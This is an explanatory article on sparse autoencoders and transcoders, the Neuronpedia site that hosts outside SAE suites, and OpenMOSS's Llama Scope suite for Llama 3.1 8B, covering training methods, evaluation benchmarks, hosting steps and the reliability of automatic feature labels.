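# Third-party sparse autoencoder suites on Neuronpedia, including Llama Scope

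## Sparse autoencoders and the site that hosts them

Neuronpedia is a public website that shows what the internal parts of language models respond to. Each part has a page with the passages of text that activate it most strongly, where visitors can also enter new text to see whether it responds. Most of these parts are features, which researchers extract from a model with a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, created the site in 2023. Many of its SAEs come from outside groups, including OpenAI, the research group EleutherAI and the OpenMOSS team at Fudan University in Shanghai, whose Llama Scope suite covers every layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

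### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, its activation vector, and revises that list layer by layer. The running version of the list is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Each layer also contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block of units called neurons. The obvious way to learn what a model represents is to examine the neurons one at a time to see what activates each.

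This mostly fails because a typical neuron fires for several unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis: a model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons, so it stores each concept as a direction in activation space. Each direction is spread over many neurons, and the directions overlap slightly.

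Elhage, Hume and colleagues showed this in a small network in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). They gave the network five features of unequal importance and two dimensions to store them in. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon.

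Overlapping features interfere with each other, since one active feature looks like faint activity in its neighbours. Rare features cause little interference because they are seldom active at the same time. Large models also have far more room for features than the toy model. A space of n dimensions holds only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of directions at almost right angles grows exponentially with n.

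It is less certain how far the result carries over to real models. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what to generalise from their small networks. He, Shu and colleagues built their suite on the hypothesis. In *Llama Scope* (2024), they mention a counterexample, a recurrent network that stores sequences non-linearly, but still consider the framework valuable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes polysemanticity, the problem the framework addresses, as pervasive in current state-of-the-art models.

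### How a sparse autoencoder works

If a model really does pack many rarely used directions into a smaller space, it should be possible to unpack them. An SAE attempts this in two steps. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a much longer list of feature strengths, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from that list:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, b_enc and b_dec are constant offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Each row of W_enc detects one feature. The matching column of W_dec is that feature's direction, which the SAE adds to the reconstruction x̂ when the feature is active.

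In Llama 3.1 8B, the activation vector has 4,096 numbers, nearly all of them non-zero and none of them meaningful alone. The smaller SAEs in Llama Scope have 32,768 features, eight times as many, of which about 50 are active on a typical token. The SAE rewrites the vector as a sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by a strength. Anyone who knows what those features stand for has a rough list of what the model is representing at that token.

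Training an autoencoder only to reconstruct x accurately would not keep the number of active features small. With eight times more features than dimensions, it could copy x perfectly by using thousands of features at once. Three methods are commonly used to reduce that number.

The oldest adds an L1 penalty to the training objective, which becomes

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |f_i(x)|

where the coefficient λ sets how much sparsity counts against accuracy. The trouble is that the penalty falls on the size of each strength as well as on the number of active features. Training therefore pushes all strengths below their proper values, an error known as shrinkage. There is a loophole too, which Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, describe: scaling the encoder down and the decoder up lowers the penalty without switching a single feature off. Designers close it by fixing the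 length of the decoder's columns, or by counting that length in the penalty.

TopK drops the penalty. It keeps the K largest feature strengths on each token, sets the rest to zero, and trains only for reconstruction. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), by Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, brought the method to language models. It remains in use, and *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) adopts it to avoid shrinkage. TopK keeps the same number of features for every token, whether the token is a comma or a key word in a legal argument, so a feature can be set to zero just because others are stronger.

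JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold θ. Scores above θ pass through unchanged and scores below it become zero, so the number of active features can vary from token to token. Training penalizes the number of active features, which does not change smoothly as a threshold moves and so provides no usable gradient for ordinary gradient descent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore estimate the gradient from scores close to the threshold.

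Suppose four features have raw scores of 3.0, 1.2, 0.2 and −0.5 on some token. ReLU removes only the −0.5 and keeps the 0.2, which is probably noise. TopK with K = 2 keeps 3.0 and 1.2. JumpReLU with thresholds of 0.5 keeps the same two here, but might keep one or four on the next token. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that on Google's Gemma 2 9B, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as faithfully as TopK at equal sparsity, and often slightly more so, while features from the two methods were about equally easy to interpret. The Llama Scope team combined the two methods by training with TopK and then converting the results to JumpReLU.

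### Two numbers for judging an SAE

L0 is the average number of features active on a token. Explained variance measures how much of the original vector survives the rewriting. He and colleagues define it as

EV = 1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

so that a perfect reconstruction scores 1. (Strictly, variance is spread around a mean, and this formula does not subtract one. Groups that do subtract it will get different figures for the same SAE.) The two numbers pull against each other, since allowing more active features nearly always improves the reconstruction, and neither means much without the other.

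As a third check, most groups run the language model with the SAE's reconstruction in place of the real activations and measure how much worse it predicts the next token. Joseph Bloom, then an independent researcher, reported all three checks for the twelve SAEs he published in February 2024 as *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. About 12 active features explained 99% of the variance at layer 0, while 71 explained 92% at layer 9. The model's prediction loss, normally 3.3, stayed below 3.6 with any one of the SAEs inserted.

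Such figures depend on test conditions such as text length. Another researcher ran Bloom's layer 1 SAE on longer texts and got a loss of 6.45, compared with the 3.33 Bloom had reported. On texts of 128 tokens, the length Bloom had used, their results agreed.

### Transcoders

An SAE is trained to reconstruct its input vector, which gives a sparse description of the model's state at that point. A transcoder is trained to approximate the computation of a layer's MLP by predicting the MLP's output from its input x. Both have a wide encoder and decoder with few active features, but the transcoder's training error compares its output with MLP(x) instead of x.

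The difference matters for circuit analysis, which traces how features in early layers give rise to features in later ones. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) give an example in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. Suppose an experiment on one sentence shows that a feature for Polish surnames, before the MLP, helps activate a feature after it. We still don't know whether English surnames would have the same effect, or whether the later feature is inactive in some sentences where the Polish surname feature is active. SAEs cannot be used to answer these questions, because the path between the two features runs through many neurons whose behaviour changes with every input.

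With transcoders in place of the MLPs, the direct contribution of an earlier feature i to a later feature j becomes a product:

(strength of i on this token) × (decoder direction of i · encoder direction of j)

Only the first factor depends on the text. The second is the dot product of two fixed vectors, which anyone can compute from the weights without running the model. A similar calculation gives the vocabulary tokens that would most directly activate a feature. For one feature in GPT-2 Small's first layer, the top results were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so a reader can identify it as a surname detector without looking at any sentences.

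Transcoder features do not seem to be less interpretable than SAE features. Dunefsky and colleagues judged a mix of 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features without knowing which type each was, and found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. The sample is small, and the largest model they used had 1.4 billion parameters. The factorisation also describes the transcoder, so it holds for the model only to the extent that the transcoder imitates it accurately.

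### Why share suites, and why weights are not enough

A single SAE can be quick and cheap to train. Bloom trained one with 25,000 features in about three hours, and said an earlier 20-hour run cost perhaps ten dollars. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) also reports about three hours of training per SAE, on four of Google's TPU chips, for a model with two billion parameters.

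Training a suite of SAEs is expensive because circuit work needs them at many places in the model. Llama Scope has 256, covering 32 layers with four positions in each and two sizes at each position. A team may also have to train several times before it has a set worth keeping, because some runs leave many dead features, which never fire, and others produce dense features, which fire all the time and mean nothing in particular. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), which describes Google DeepMind's suite for its Gemma 2 models, identifies the cost of a comprehensive suite as what limits such research outside industry. *Llama Scope*, by He and colleagues, cites the same cost as the reason for releasing its SAEs, so that others do not have to train them again.

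A Llama Scope file stores each feature as a row of 4,096 numbers, a column of 4,096 more and an offset, with no name. To find out what the feature responds to, someone has to run the model over a large body of text, record where the feature fires, collect the strongest cases and, usually, have a language model write a label for them. Neuronpedia's *SAE Features* page describes the dashboard that presents the results. It shows the top activating texts, the output tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses, and other statistics, and it has a box for testing new text. The box matters because, as Bloom warned, the strongest examples can be very misleading about what a feature does the rest of the time.

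Computing all this for a big suite is a substantial project in itself. Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, sought a separate grant to generate 40 million dashboards with automatic labels for Gemma Scope. It planned to spend all of the money on computing.

### From a neuron game to a host for suites

*Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, 2025) recounts that the site began in the summer of 2023, before it hosted SAEs, as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. It used data and code from OpenAI and from Neuroscope, a neuron catalogue by the researcher Neel Nanda. Lin wanted the public to write the explanations of the neurons, so he turned the task into a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. A language model did the scoring, and Lin personally paid about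 24 cents for each score. The scoring was poor at rewarding explanations that took context into account.

Players also struggled with polysemanticity. When one asked how to explain a neuron with several meanings, Lin suggested joining them with an "or", as in "the letter c in a word or names of towns near Berlin". Later in 2023 the game gained its first SAE features, from Hoagy Cunningham, Logan Riggs and Aiden Ewart. Only about 3,000 were live, but Lin found them less muddled than neurons. He then uploaded an SAE that OpenAI had released for GPT-2 Small and reported on its 325,000 active directions in *Exploring OpenAI's Latent Directions*.

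Bloom's twelve SAEs followed in February 2024. Lin saw the post, computed activations for roughly the first 3,000 features in each layer, and put them on Neuronpedia. He told Bloom afterwards in a comment, hoping Bloom did not mind. He did not know how to credit the work, so he labelled it RES-JB, for "Residuals by Joseph Bloom". Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder* page still uses this label to explain how the site names things. Lin did the same for Dunefsky and Chlenski a few months later, posting about 22,000 dashboards for one layer of their transcoders.

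In early 2024 Neuronpedia retired the game and shifted its focus to serving researchers, mainly by hosting SAEs. Lin credits Bloom with this direction. On 31 March 2025 Lin released the code and data as open source. The public data then totalled more than 4 terabytes and covered 11 models and more than 60 million features, with over 50 million explanations and 3 billion recorded activations. In November 2026 the site returned to neurons, its original subject, and Neuronpedia's *Introduction* now lists 8.6 million MLP neurons in 10 models alongside the SAEs.

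### Decode Research and the outside groups

Bloom then co-founded Decode Research, which he describes as an infrastructure organisation for AI safety research, and later moved to the UK AI Security Institute. The Gemma Scope grant request listed Bloom, Curt Tigges and Lin as the team. Decode Research's projects include Neuronpedia and SAELens, the open-source library that many researchers use to train and load SAEs.

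A suite counts as in-house if Decode Research or its close collaborators trained it, and as outside otherwise. The classification doesn't depend on who computed the dashboards, since Lin made them for Bloom, Dunefsky and Chlenski without any of them asking. David Chanin's SAEs for Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 are in-house because Chanin maintains SAELens with Bloom. The suites from OpenMOSS, OpenAI, EleutherAI, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Alibaba are outside. Gemma Scope is a borderline case because Google DeepMind trained it but announced it with a demonstration on Neuronpedia, and Decode Research raised money for its dashboards.

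Bloom trained his GPT-2 suite before he had any role at Neuronpedia. He did so in MATS, a mentoring programme for safety researchers, with Nanda and Arthur Conmy as mentors and money from the Manifund regranting programme and Lightspeed Grants. The suite was uploaded to Neuronpedia without his asking, while he was still an outsider, and later became the site's standard in-house example.

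## How an outside suite becomes a hosted release

After Neuronpedia turned to SAEs in early 2024, outside groups could apply to have theirs hosted. *Announcing Neuronpedia*, the launch post for the new version, linked to an application form that took less than five minutes to fill out. In *Upload Your SAEs*, the Neuronpedia team promised applicants a reply within 72 hours. The team called the process "somewhat manual right now" and expected to automate it soon.

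That page was still online in February 2026, but the automation was not yet in place. Two months later, contributors still had to email Lin for the final upload, according to the instructions in Neuronpedia's code repository. Neuronpedia still takes outside work, and in May 2026 it invited researchers to contribute a newer kind of tool, "similar to what we do for circuit tracer and SAEs". As of November 2026, the introduction to its documentation mentions no form. It gives an email address and describes the team as adding new research itself. It is unclear whether Neuronpedia still keeps its promise to reply within 72 hours, and that promise never covered finishing a page.

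### From weights to dashboards

The repository's README, its introductory manual, has the fullest account of the steps. Neuronpedia marks that part as under construction.

The group that trained the SAEs first uploads the weights to Hugging Face. Someone must then add an entry to SAELens's list of pretrained SAEs so that the library can load them. The entry gives the model, the Hugging Face location, the L0 of each SAE and the address its features will have on Neuronpedia. If the files don't follow SAELens's layout, the entry also names a function that converts them during loading. The group can write the entry itself and propose it as a change to SAELens, or leave the work to Decode Research.

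SAELens is therefore a shared format mainly in that it can convert the others. OpenMOSS still maintains its own library, llamascopium (formerly *lm-saes*), and Llama Scope's Hugging Face page links to both libraries. The Hugging Face user suchitg has also re-uploaded one of the Llama Scope SAEs in SAELens format to *llama_scope_lxr_8x*.

SAEDashboard then computes what each feature page shows. Decode Research adapted the program (*SAE Dashboard*, 2024) from a tool by Callum McDougall that imitated Anthropic's published feature pages. It runs the language model over 24,576 passages of 128 tokens each, about 3.1 million tokens in all. Neuronpedia estimates that one SAE takes between 30 minutes and a few hours, so one machine would need at least five days, and possibly more than a month, for the 256 SAEs in Llama Scope.

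SAEDashboard has a component that writes Neuronpedia's files. Decode Research described it as internal, but the README gives the commands for it, so an outside group with a suitable GPU can run it. A script then converts the output, and the Neuronpedia team uploads the result to the site's storage before it is imported into the database.

### Labels and live testing

For producing automatic labels in bulk, Neuronpedia points contributors to EleutherAI's Delphi library and a script that follows OpenAI's method. Visitors can vote on these labels, request one from another model or write their own.

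Live testing takes more resources to maintain than a dashboard, which is a stored record. Testing new text requires a running language model, and so does steering, which changes a model's output by adding a feature's direction to its activations. Each model needs its own server, so coverage is uneven, even within one suite. For example, Neuronpedia offers a search by live inference for Llama Scope's smaller SAE at layer 16, but not on its page for the larger SAE at layer 1.

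In August 2026 Neuronpedia moved all its production work to new software, interp-engine. *Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) reported more than 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's Transformers library on a large model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The speed lets the site host larger models and allow users more requests. The software also gives 34 positions inside a model the same names in every architecture, so researchers can compare the same position in Gemma and Llama without looking up what each model's code calls it. Lin's team checked interp-engine's outputs against other tools on more than 50 models and found errors in some of those tools.

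### Running a private copy

Until March 2025, an outside group that wanted these pages needed Lin's team to make them. Lin said one reason for releasing the code was that these collaborations depended on his team's engineering time and so did not scale. Anyone can now run a public or private copy of Neuronpedia and load their own SAEs into it. They can also export their dashboards and labels for others to import, although Lin's team still has to place the files in the public store.

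A new copy of Neuronpedia starts with an empty database, and importing a single SAE's data can take up to an hour. The import tool cannot resume after an interruption and does not check that all the data arrived. The software supports only one inference server at a time on a local machine. Lin expected his own team to keep doing most of the work in collaborations for the near future.

People who only want the data can get it more easily through the site's public API, which lets programs request records, or through bulk downloads. According to Neuronpedia's *API and Exports*, complete downloads existed for some SAEs, and the team could usually supply others within 48 hours of an email.

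### An address for every feature

Neuronpedia sorts its contents into releases, source sets, sources and features. A release usually accompanies one paper and may hold several source sets. Neuronpedia's example is P70D-SM, a release for the small model Pythia-70M with one set each for attention outputs, MLP activations and the residual stream. A source set applies one method at one kind of position across layers. Each source in it is a single SAE at one layer. Each feature in that SAE has an index number.

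The release does not appear in a feature's address, which needs only the model, the source and the index. Take llama3.1-8b/24-llamascope-res-32k/20995:

- "llama3.1-8b" is the model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in its base version.
- "24-llamascope-res-32k" is the source. The number is the layer, counted from zero, so this is the twenty-fifth of 32. "Llamascope" is the suite, "res" the residual stream and "32k" the approximate number of features.
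- "20995" is the feature's index within that SAE.

Adding "/api/feature/" before this path returns the same information as JSON, a text format that programs can read. Neuronpedia's Python library uses the same three parts to fetch a feature. The page also provides code for embedding the dashboard in another website, and links pasted into Slack or Twitter show a preview.

The format of Neuronpedia names varies between groups. Neuronpedia's original rule put the layer first, then a description, then the author, as in Bloom's "9-res-jb". Llama Scope's names put the suite before the description and add a width. OpenMOSS calls the SAE in the example L24R-8x, where "8x" means that it has eight times as many features as the model has dimensions. The SAELens entry connects this name to the Neuronpedia one.

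### Reading a Llama Scope page

Neuronpedia's page for feature 20995 labels it "phrases indicating the temporal context of research documents". OpenAI's GPT-4o mini generated the label at the request of the site's automated account. The page also lists the output tokens that the feature's direction promotes most: " paper" (score 0.75), "paper" (0.60), several variants with capitals or punctuation, the Chinese character for paper, and " article". The most suppressed token, " Books", scores only −0.15.

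The label and the tokens do not quite match. Both would make sense if the feature fires on phrases like "in a recent" just before the word "paper". In that case, the label describes the surrounding text but omits the feature's most obvious effect, making "paper" more likely as the next word. A reader could test this by comparing the feature's activations on passages that mention a recent paper with those on passages that mention a recent flood.

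An activation density of 0.046% means the feature fires on about one token in 2,200, or roughly 1,400 of the dashboard's 3.1 million tokens. The page's configuration section lists where the weights are stored on Hugging Face, the position in the model (the residual stream after layer 24), the number of features (32,768) and the type of SAE (JumpReLU). Both the training data and the dashboard's passages come from SlimPajama, a large collection of mostly web text.

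However, the dashboard's passages are 128 tokens long, the setting that Neuronpedia tells contributors to keep, while OpenMOSS trained on texts of 1,024 tokens. Llama Scope's training included the first 128 positions of every text, so this mismatch is less serious than running an SAE on longer texts than it was trained on, which nearly doubled the model's loss in the test of Bloom's layer 1 SAE. But a feature that depends on something several hundred tokens earlier, such as a contract's definition of a term, may look inactive or random on its dashboard.

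Other pages have larger gaps. Neuronpedia's page for feature 82294 in the larger SAE at layer 17 shows "No Configuration Found" where the location of the weights should be. The layer 1 page without live search shows the same message. Feature 82294 fires on 0.003% of tokens, or about 94 times in the dashboard sample. GPT-4o mini labelled it "references to API endpoints and related programming elements". Two of its top tokens, ".ObjectMeta" and " toJson", fit that label, but the list also includes "riday" and "izzato", and no token on it scores above 0.07. I would not rely on the label without reading the passages.

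Getting a second label from another small model helps only a little. For one Gemma Scope feature, Neuronpedia shows a label by GPT-4o mini about mentions of "source", particularly in connection with files and data. A visitor then requested a label from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, which connected the word with "sourcing information". Both labels identify the word, but they describe its context differently.

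The dates listed on Neuronpedia also need checking. Its *Llama3.1-8B* page lists Llama Scope under July 2024, three months before the suite's paper. He and colleagues still described their Neuronpedia pages as "In progress" in November 2024, so hosting cannot have begun in July. EleutherAI's SAEs for the same model have the same date, which may come from Meta's release of Llama 3.1 that month.

### Compared with a journal and with Hugging Face

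Neuronpedia checks only that a suite's weights load and its dashboards run. Unlike a journal, it doesn't require anyone to review the quality of the features before release. Hugging Face doesn't either, but anyone can upload there immediately, while a suite needs the Neuronpedia team's help to appear on the main site. In October 2026, the team's list of 35 releases included two with "Under Peer Review" in place of the authors' names. The label referred to a review outside Neuronpedia and was probably years out of date, since both releases were at the bottom of the list, next to Bloom's SAEs from February 2024.

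Citing Neuronpedia's suggested reference for a Llama Scope feature would not credit the people who trained the SAE, because it lists Lin, the platform and the year 2023. The release page, however, credits He and colleagues as the OpenMOSS team and links to their paper and weights, so an author can cite both the paper and the feature's URL.

Hugging Face is clearly better at versioning than Neuronpedia. It gives every change an identifier and keeps the earlier files, as shown by the history of *sae-evals*, a set of benchmark results that Neuronpedia stores there. A Neuronpedia address contains no version number. The site sometimes makes a new release instead, as it did for two rounds of the same benchmark, but a reader who returns to a feature page can't easily tell whether someone has recomputed the dashboard.

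Permanence is harder to judge. Journals usually have outside archives and permanent identifiers for their papers, whereas Neuronpedia depends on a small organisation funded by grants and donations. But Decode Research has released the code and data under the permissive MIT licence, so others could rebuild the pages if the site closed. The dashboards would be easier to preserve than live testing, which someone would have to pay to run.

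Neuronpedia makes a suite much easier to inspect, but the evidence that the suite is good still has to come from the paper. Hugging Face remains the better record of exactly which weights the group released.

### SAEBench and the comparison of suites

One aim of *Announcing Neuronpedia* was to help researchers find the best SAEs and compare their strengths and weaknesses. Dashboards with the same layout make individual features easier to compare but do not show which SAE is better overall. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) proposed eight measures for comparing SAEs overall. Lin, Bloom and Curt Tigges of Decode Research were among its lead authors, and Neuronpedia hosts a browser for the results.

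| Measure | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the model predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations |
| Automated interpretability | Whether a language model can use a feature's label to predict which passages activate it |
| Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features are enough to detect a known concept, such as sentiment |
| Feature absorption | How often a general feature stays silent because a more specific one has taken over |
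| RAVEL | Whether editing features can move Paris to Japan while the model still has Parisians speaking French |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes dangerous biology knowledge and spares the rest |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | Whether deleting a few features stops a classifier from using gender to guess professions |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | Whether deleting the features for one category harms only that category's classifier |

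Absorption occurs when a specific feature takes over from a general one on some inputs. For example, an SAE might have one feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both should fire on "short", but training rewards having fewer active features, so the SAE can build "starts with S" into the "short" feature and leave the general feature off. The general feature then appears to detect words that start with S, with unexplained exceptions.

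SCR has a simple formula:

SCR = (A_ablated − A_biased) / (A_ideal − A_biased)

A_biased is the accuracy of a classifier that has learned the wrong cue, A_ablated is its accuracy after some features are deleted, and A_ideal is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on the right concept. If these are 60%, 75% and 90%, the score is 0.5, because deleting the features raised accuracy by 15 of the 30 points between A_biased and A_ideal.

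Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 200 SAEs of seven types and found that better reconstruction did not reliably improve results on other measures. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn concepts at several levels of generality, reconstructed activations slightly less well than TopK SAEs but did best on five of the eight measures. Larger SAEs usually reconstructed activations better and had more predictable features, but in most types absorption also increased with size. No L0 value was best on every measure, but 50 to 150 was a reasonable compromise. Simpler methods that don't use SAEs still beat SAEs on several tasks.

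Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024) reported in the beta version of *SAEBench* that ReLU SAEs had relatively little absorption, but after they improved the training, ReLU SAEs had the most. They think the first result came from the many dead features in the original SAEs. Neuronpedia keeps both sets of results as separate releases.

Some of these measures may be unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, tested six of the benchmark's evaluations and recommended dropping SCR and TPP. At some settings, both scores fell as an SAE received more training. On artificial data with known features, a perfect SAE scored lower on SCR than 11 of 35 trained ones. A newer version of sparse probing, with 113 datasets instead of five, was the most reliable measure, but it was still weak at distinguishing similar SAEs. SCR and TPP are two of the five measures on which Matryoshka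 SAEs did best, so their lead is less certain. Chanin works at Decode Research and co-authored SAEBench, which gives his criticism some weight.

The main problem for outside suites is benchmark coverage. Karvonen and colleagues trained their own SAEs on one middle layer each of Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-160M, and added results for some of Gemma Scope. Their paper has no scores for Llama Scope, or for the hosted suites from OpenAI, EleutherAI, Apollo Research, Goodfire or Alibaba. In principle, the benchmark is open to all of them, because its software package, *A framework for evaluating sparse autoencoders*, can load SAEs through SAELens. It runs on a single 24-gigabyte GPU for Gemma 2 2B. At the target of one to two hours per SAE, evaluating all of Llama Scope would take 11 to 21 days, and probably longer because its model is bigger.

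Even then, most of the scores would only allow fair comparisons between SAEs for the same language model. Llama Scope and EleutherAI's suite both cover Llama 3.1 8B, so they could be compared directly. If either were ranked against Gemma Scope, a difference in score could come from the language models instead of the SAEs.

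## Llama Scope: how it was trained, tested and extended

The OpenMOSS team began using SAEs in its own research in February 2024, when it traced circuits in a small model that plays the board game Othello. On 29 October, it released Llama Scope for others to use. In the release notes of OpenMOSS's *Language-Model-SAEs* (2024), the team called the suite its first contribution to the open-source SAE ecosystem.

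### The 256 dictionaries

The suite covers all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. For each layer, OpenMOSS trained SAEs on the residual stream after the layer, the output of the attention block and the output of the MLP, as well as a transcoder for the MLP. Each of these four comes in two widths, so the suite has 32 × 4 × 2 = 256 dictionaries (the general name for SAEs and transcoders).

| Width | Dictionaries | Features in each | Total features |
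|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 4,096 | 128 | 32,768 | 4,194,304 |
| 32 × 4,096 | 128 | 131,072 | 16,777,216 |
| Both | 256 | | 20,971,520 |

At 8,192 numbers per feature, the whole suite holds about 172 billion numbers, more than 20 times as many as the language model itself.

Llama Scope's 21 million features overlap, so their total is not a count of separate concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. The residual stream carries much of its content from one layer to the next, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the dictionary at each layer can relearn a feature that persists. The wider SAEs also repeat much of what the narrower ones at the same position learn.

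All the training text came from SlimPajama, in passages of 1,024 tokens.

### Three changes to TopK training

Ordinary TopK keeps the K features with the largest strengths. But the size of a feature's contribution to the reconstruction is its strength times the length of its decoder direction. Suppose feature A has strength 4 and decoder length 0.5, while feature B has strength 3 and decoder length 1. A contributes 2 units and B contributes 3, but TopK with K = 1 would keep A. Some designs avoid this by fixing every decoder direction at length 1. Llama Scope lets the lengths vary and ranks features by strength times decoder length, so it would keep B.

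The second change was to start training with a much larger K, which OpenMOSS gradually lowered to 50 over the first 10% of steps. Features are close to random at the start of training, and a feature outside the top K for a token gets no training signal from that token. If K were 50 from the start, some of the 32,768 features might never be selected and so never improve. With a larger initial K, many more features could be trained early on.

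As a third change, the team replaced the TopK rule with a JumpReLU threshold after training. A feature is active if its strength, again multiplied by its decoder length, exceeds the threshold. The average number of active features stays close to K.

A fixed threshold lets users check each feature independently of the others, which is useful for monitoring a handful of features. Finding out whether feature 20995 is active takes only one encoder row, one offset and the threshold. Under TopK, it also requires computing the other 32,767 strengths, because the feature is active only if its strength is among the top 50.

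The conversion also explains why descriptions of the suite differ. Neuronpedia lists the architecture as JumpReLU, which the SAEs use when they run, while some papers call Llama Scope a set of TopK SAEs because OpenMOSS trained them with TopK.

### Reconstruction, interpretability and transfer

The new recipe cut L0, the average number of features active on a token, from about 150 in conventional SAEs trained with an L1 penalty to about 50, with equal or better reconstruction. Someone who inspects a token therefore has about a third as many features to read.

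To test whether the features were interpretable, the team had GPT-4o score 768 of them. On manual inspection, about 10% were uninterpretable. That is a respectable result, but the sample covered only about one feature in 27,000, and if the same rate held throughout, the suite would contain about two million uninterpretable features. These scores also concern only the texts on which a feature fires, and don't show whether it has the expected effect on the model's output.

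Zhengfu He and colleagues then tested the SAEs under conditions that differed from their training. On texts of 8,192 tokens, eight times the training length, reconstruction error rose by 12%, so an SAE that normally failed to reconstruct 20% of the activation vector would fail on about 22.4%. Bloom's GPT-2 SAE degraded much more on longer texts.

The other trial was on the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B, which is trained to answer questions and follow requests. Most people who use Llama use this version, but OpenMOSS trained its SAEs only on the base model. Replacing the real activations with the layer 15 SAE's reconstruction raised the base model's prediction loss by 0.162 and the instruction-tuned model's by 0.090. This means the probability of the correct next token fell by about 15% on average in the base model and about 9% in the instruction-tuned model.

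The team cautioned against concluding from this figure that the SAE works better on a model it wasn't trained on. Each increase in loss is measured from a different model's normal loss, and one model can be less sensitive to errors in an activation vector even if the SAE reconstructs that vector no better. The result does suggest that the base model's features survive instruction tuning, but it can't reveal features that tuning created, because the SAE was trained only on the base model.

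OpenMOSS also examined whether the wider SAEs, which have 131,072 features, learn new features or only split broad ones into several narrower ones, as often happens when an SAE grows. They compared the directions of features in the two widths and found a feature for Brexit in the wider SAE that had no counterpart in the narrower one. At least some of the 98,000 additional features are therefore new, but one example doesn't show what share are.

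### Testing the features against simpler methods

None of this shows that the features are more useful than existing methods. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* on probing, which means training a small classifier to detect something in a model's activations, such as whether a sentence is grammatical. They collected 113 datasets, used Gemma Scope for their main results, and replicated the core results on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope.

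The SAE probe picks the features, usually 16 or 128, whose average strength differs most between positive and negative examples, and fits a logistic regression to them. The baseline methods used the raw activations and included plain logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

With many SAEs to choose from, one of them will beat the baseline on the test data by luck. To make the comparison fair, Kantamneni and colleagues simulated a practitioner who picks the best method on validation data and only then sees the test score. They tested whether this practitioner does better when SAE probes are among the options.

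On Gemma, with plenty of balanced data, the practitioner picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets and ended up slightly worse off on average. SAEs also gave no average improvement with unbalanced classes, wrong labels or scarce data, even though they ought to have an advantage when data is scarce, because a ready-made feature for the right concept would leave little to learn.

A feature can be narrower than its label. For example, a Gemma Scope feature for mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English test sentences, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. It scored only 0.64 on French translations because it never fired on the French phrase.

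Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the paper, had themselves helped to build Gemma Scope. The paper presents its results as one data point about SAEs, not a verdict on the whole approach. Probing also requires researchers to know which concept they are looking for, while SAEs are meant to help with concepts nobody has thought to label. For that kind of exploration, the paper says SAEs have a practical advantage because sites like Neuronpedia already have the tools to label their features.

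### What Neuronpedia hosts

Llama Scope's 256 dictionaries fall into eight groups of 32, one group for each combination of the four positions and two widths. Neuronpedia has pages from at least three of these groups: the residual-stream SAEs in both widths and the narrower SAEs on MLP outputs. If every layer is present, those three groups account for 96 dictionaries. It is unclear whether the site has ever hosted the attention-output SAEs or the transcoders, but anyone who needs them can start from the weights on Hugging Face.

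Neuronpedia offers the most functions for the narrower residual-stream SAEs. Visitors can browse features, search their labels, or enter a text and search all layers at once for the features it activates. The page for layer 0 also has a search that lists the strongest features for each token, with a default density threshold of 0.75%. This filter helps because a feature that fires on every tenth token would otherwise appear in most searches and explain little.

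Neuronpedia offers fewer functions for the wider SAEs. Its page for the one at layer 3 has only browsing and label search. An MLP page can show even less. For feature 32675 at layer 22, Neuronpedia showed the label "proper nouns related to individuals and their titles or roles" and a density of 0.140%, or about 4,400 tokens in the dashboard sample, but it had the message "No Known Activations" in place of the passages. The tokens that the feature promotes most, such as "ROL" and "arser", don't help explain it, so a visitor could not check the label.

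Labels on the residual-stream pages often have no score either. GPT-4o mini described feature 1228 at the last layer as "instances of the letter 'T'", and Neuronpedia listed no test of whether that description predicts when the feature fires.

### Choosing training data by label

Researchers have nonetheless used these labels in large numbers. *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) uses one of the 131,072-feature Llama Scope SAEs to select examples for safety training. The idea is that a small set of examples can work as well as a large one if it activates the right features.

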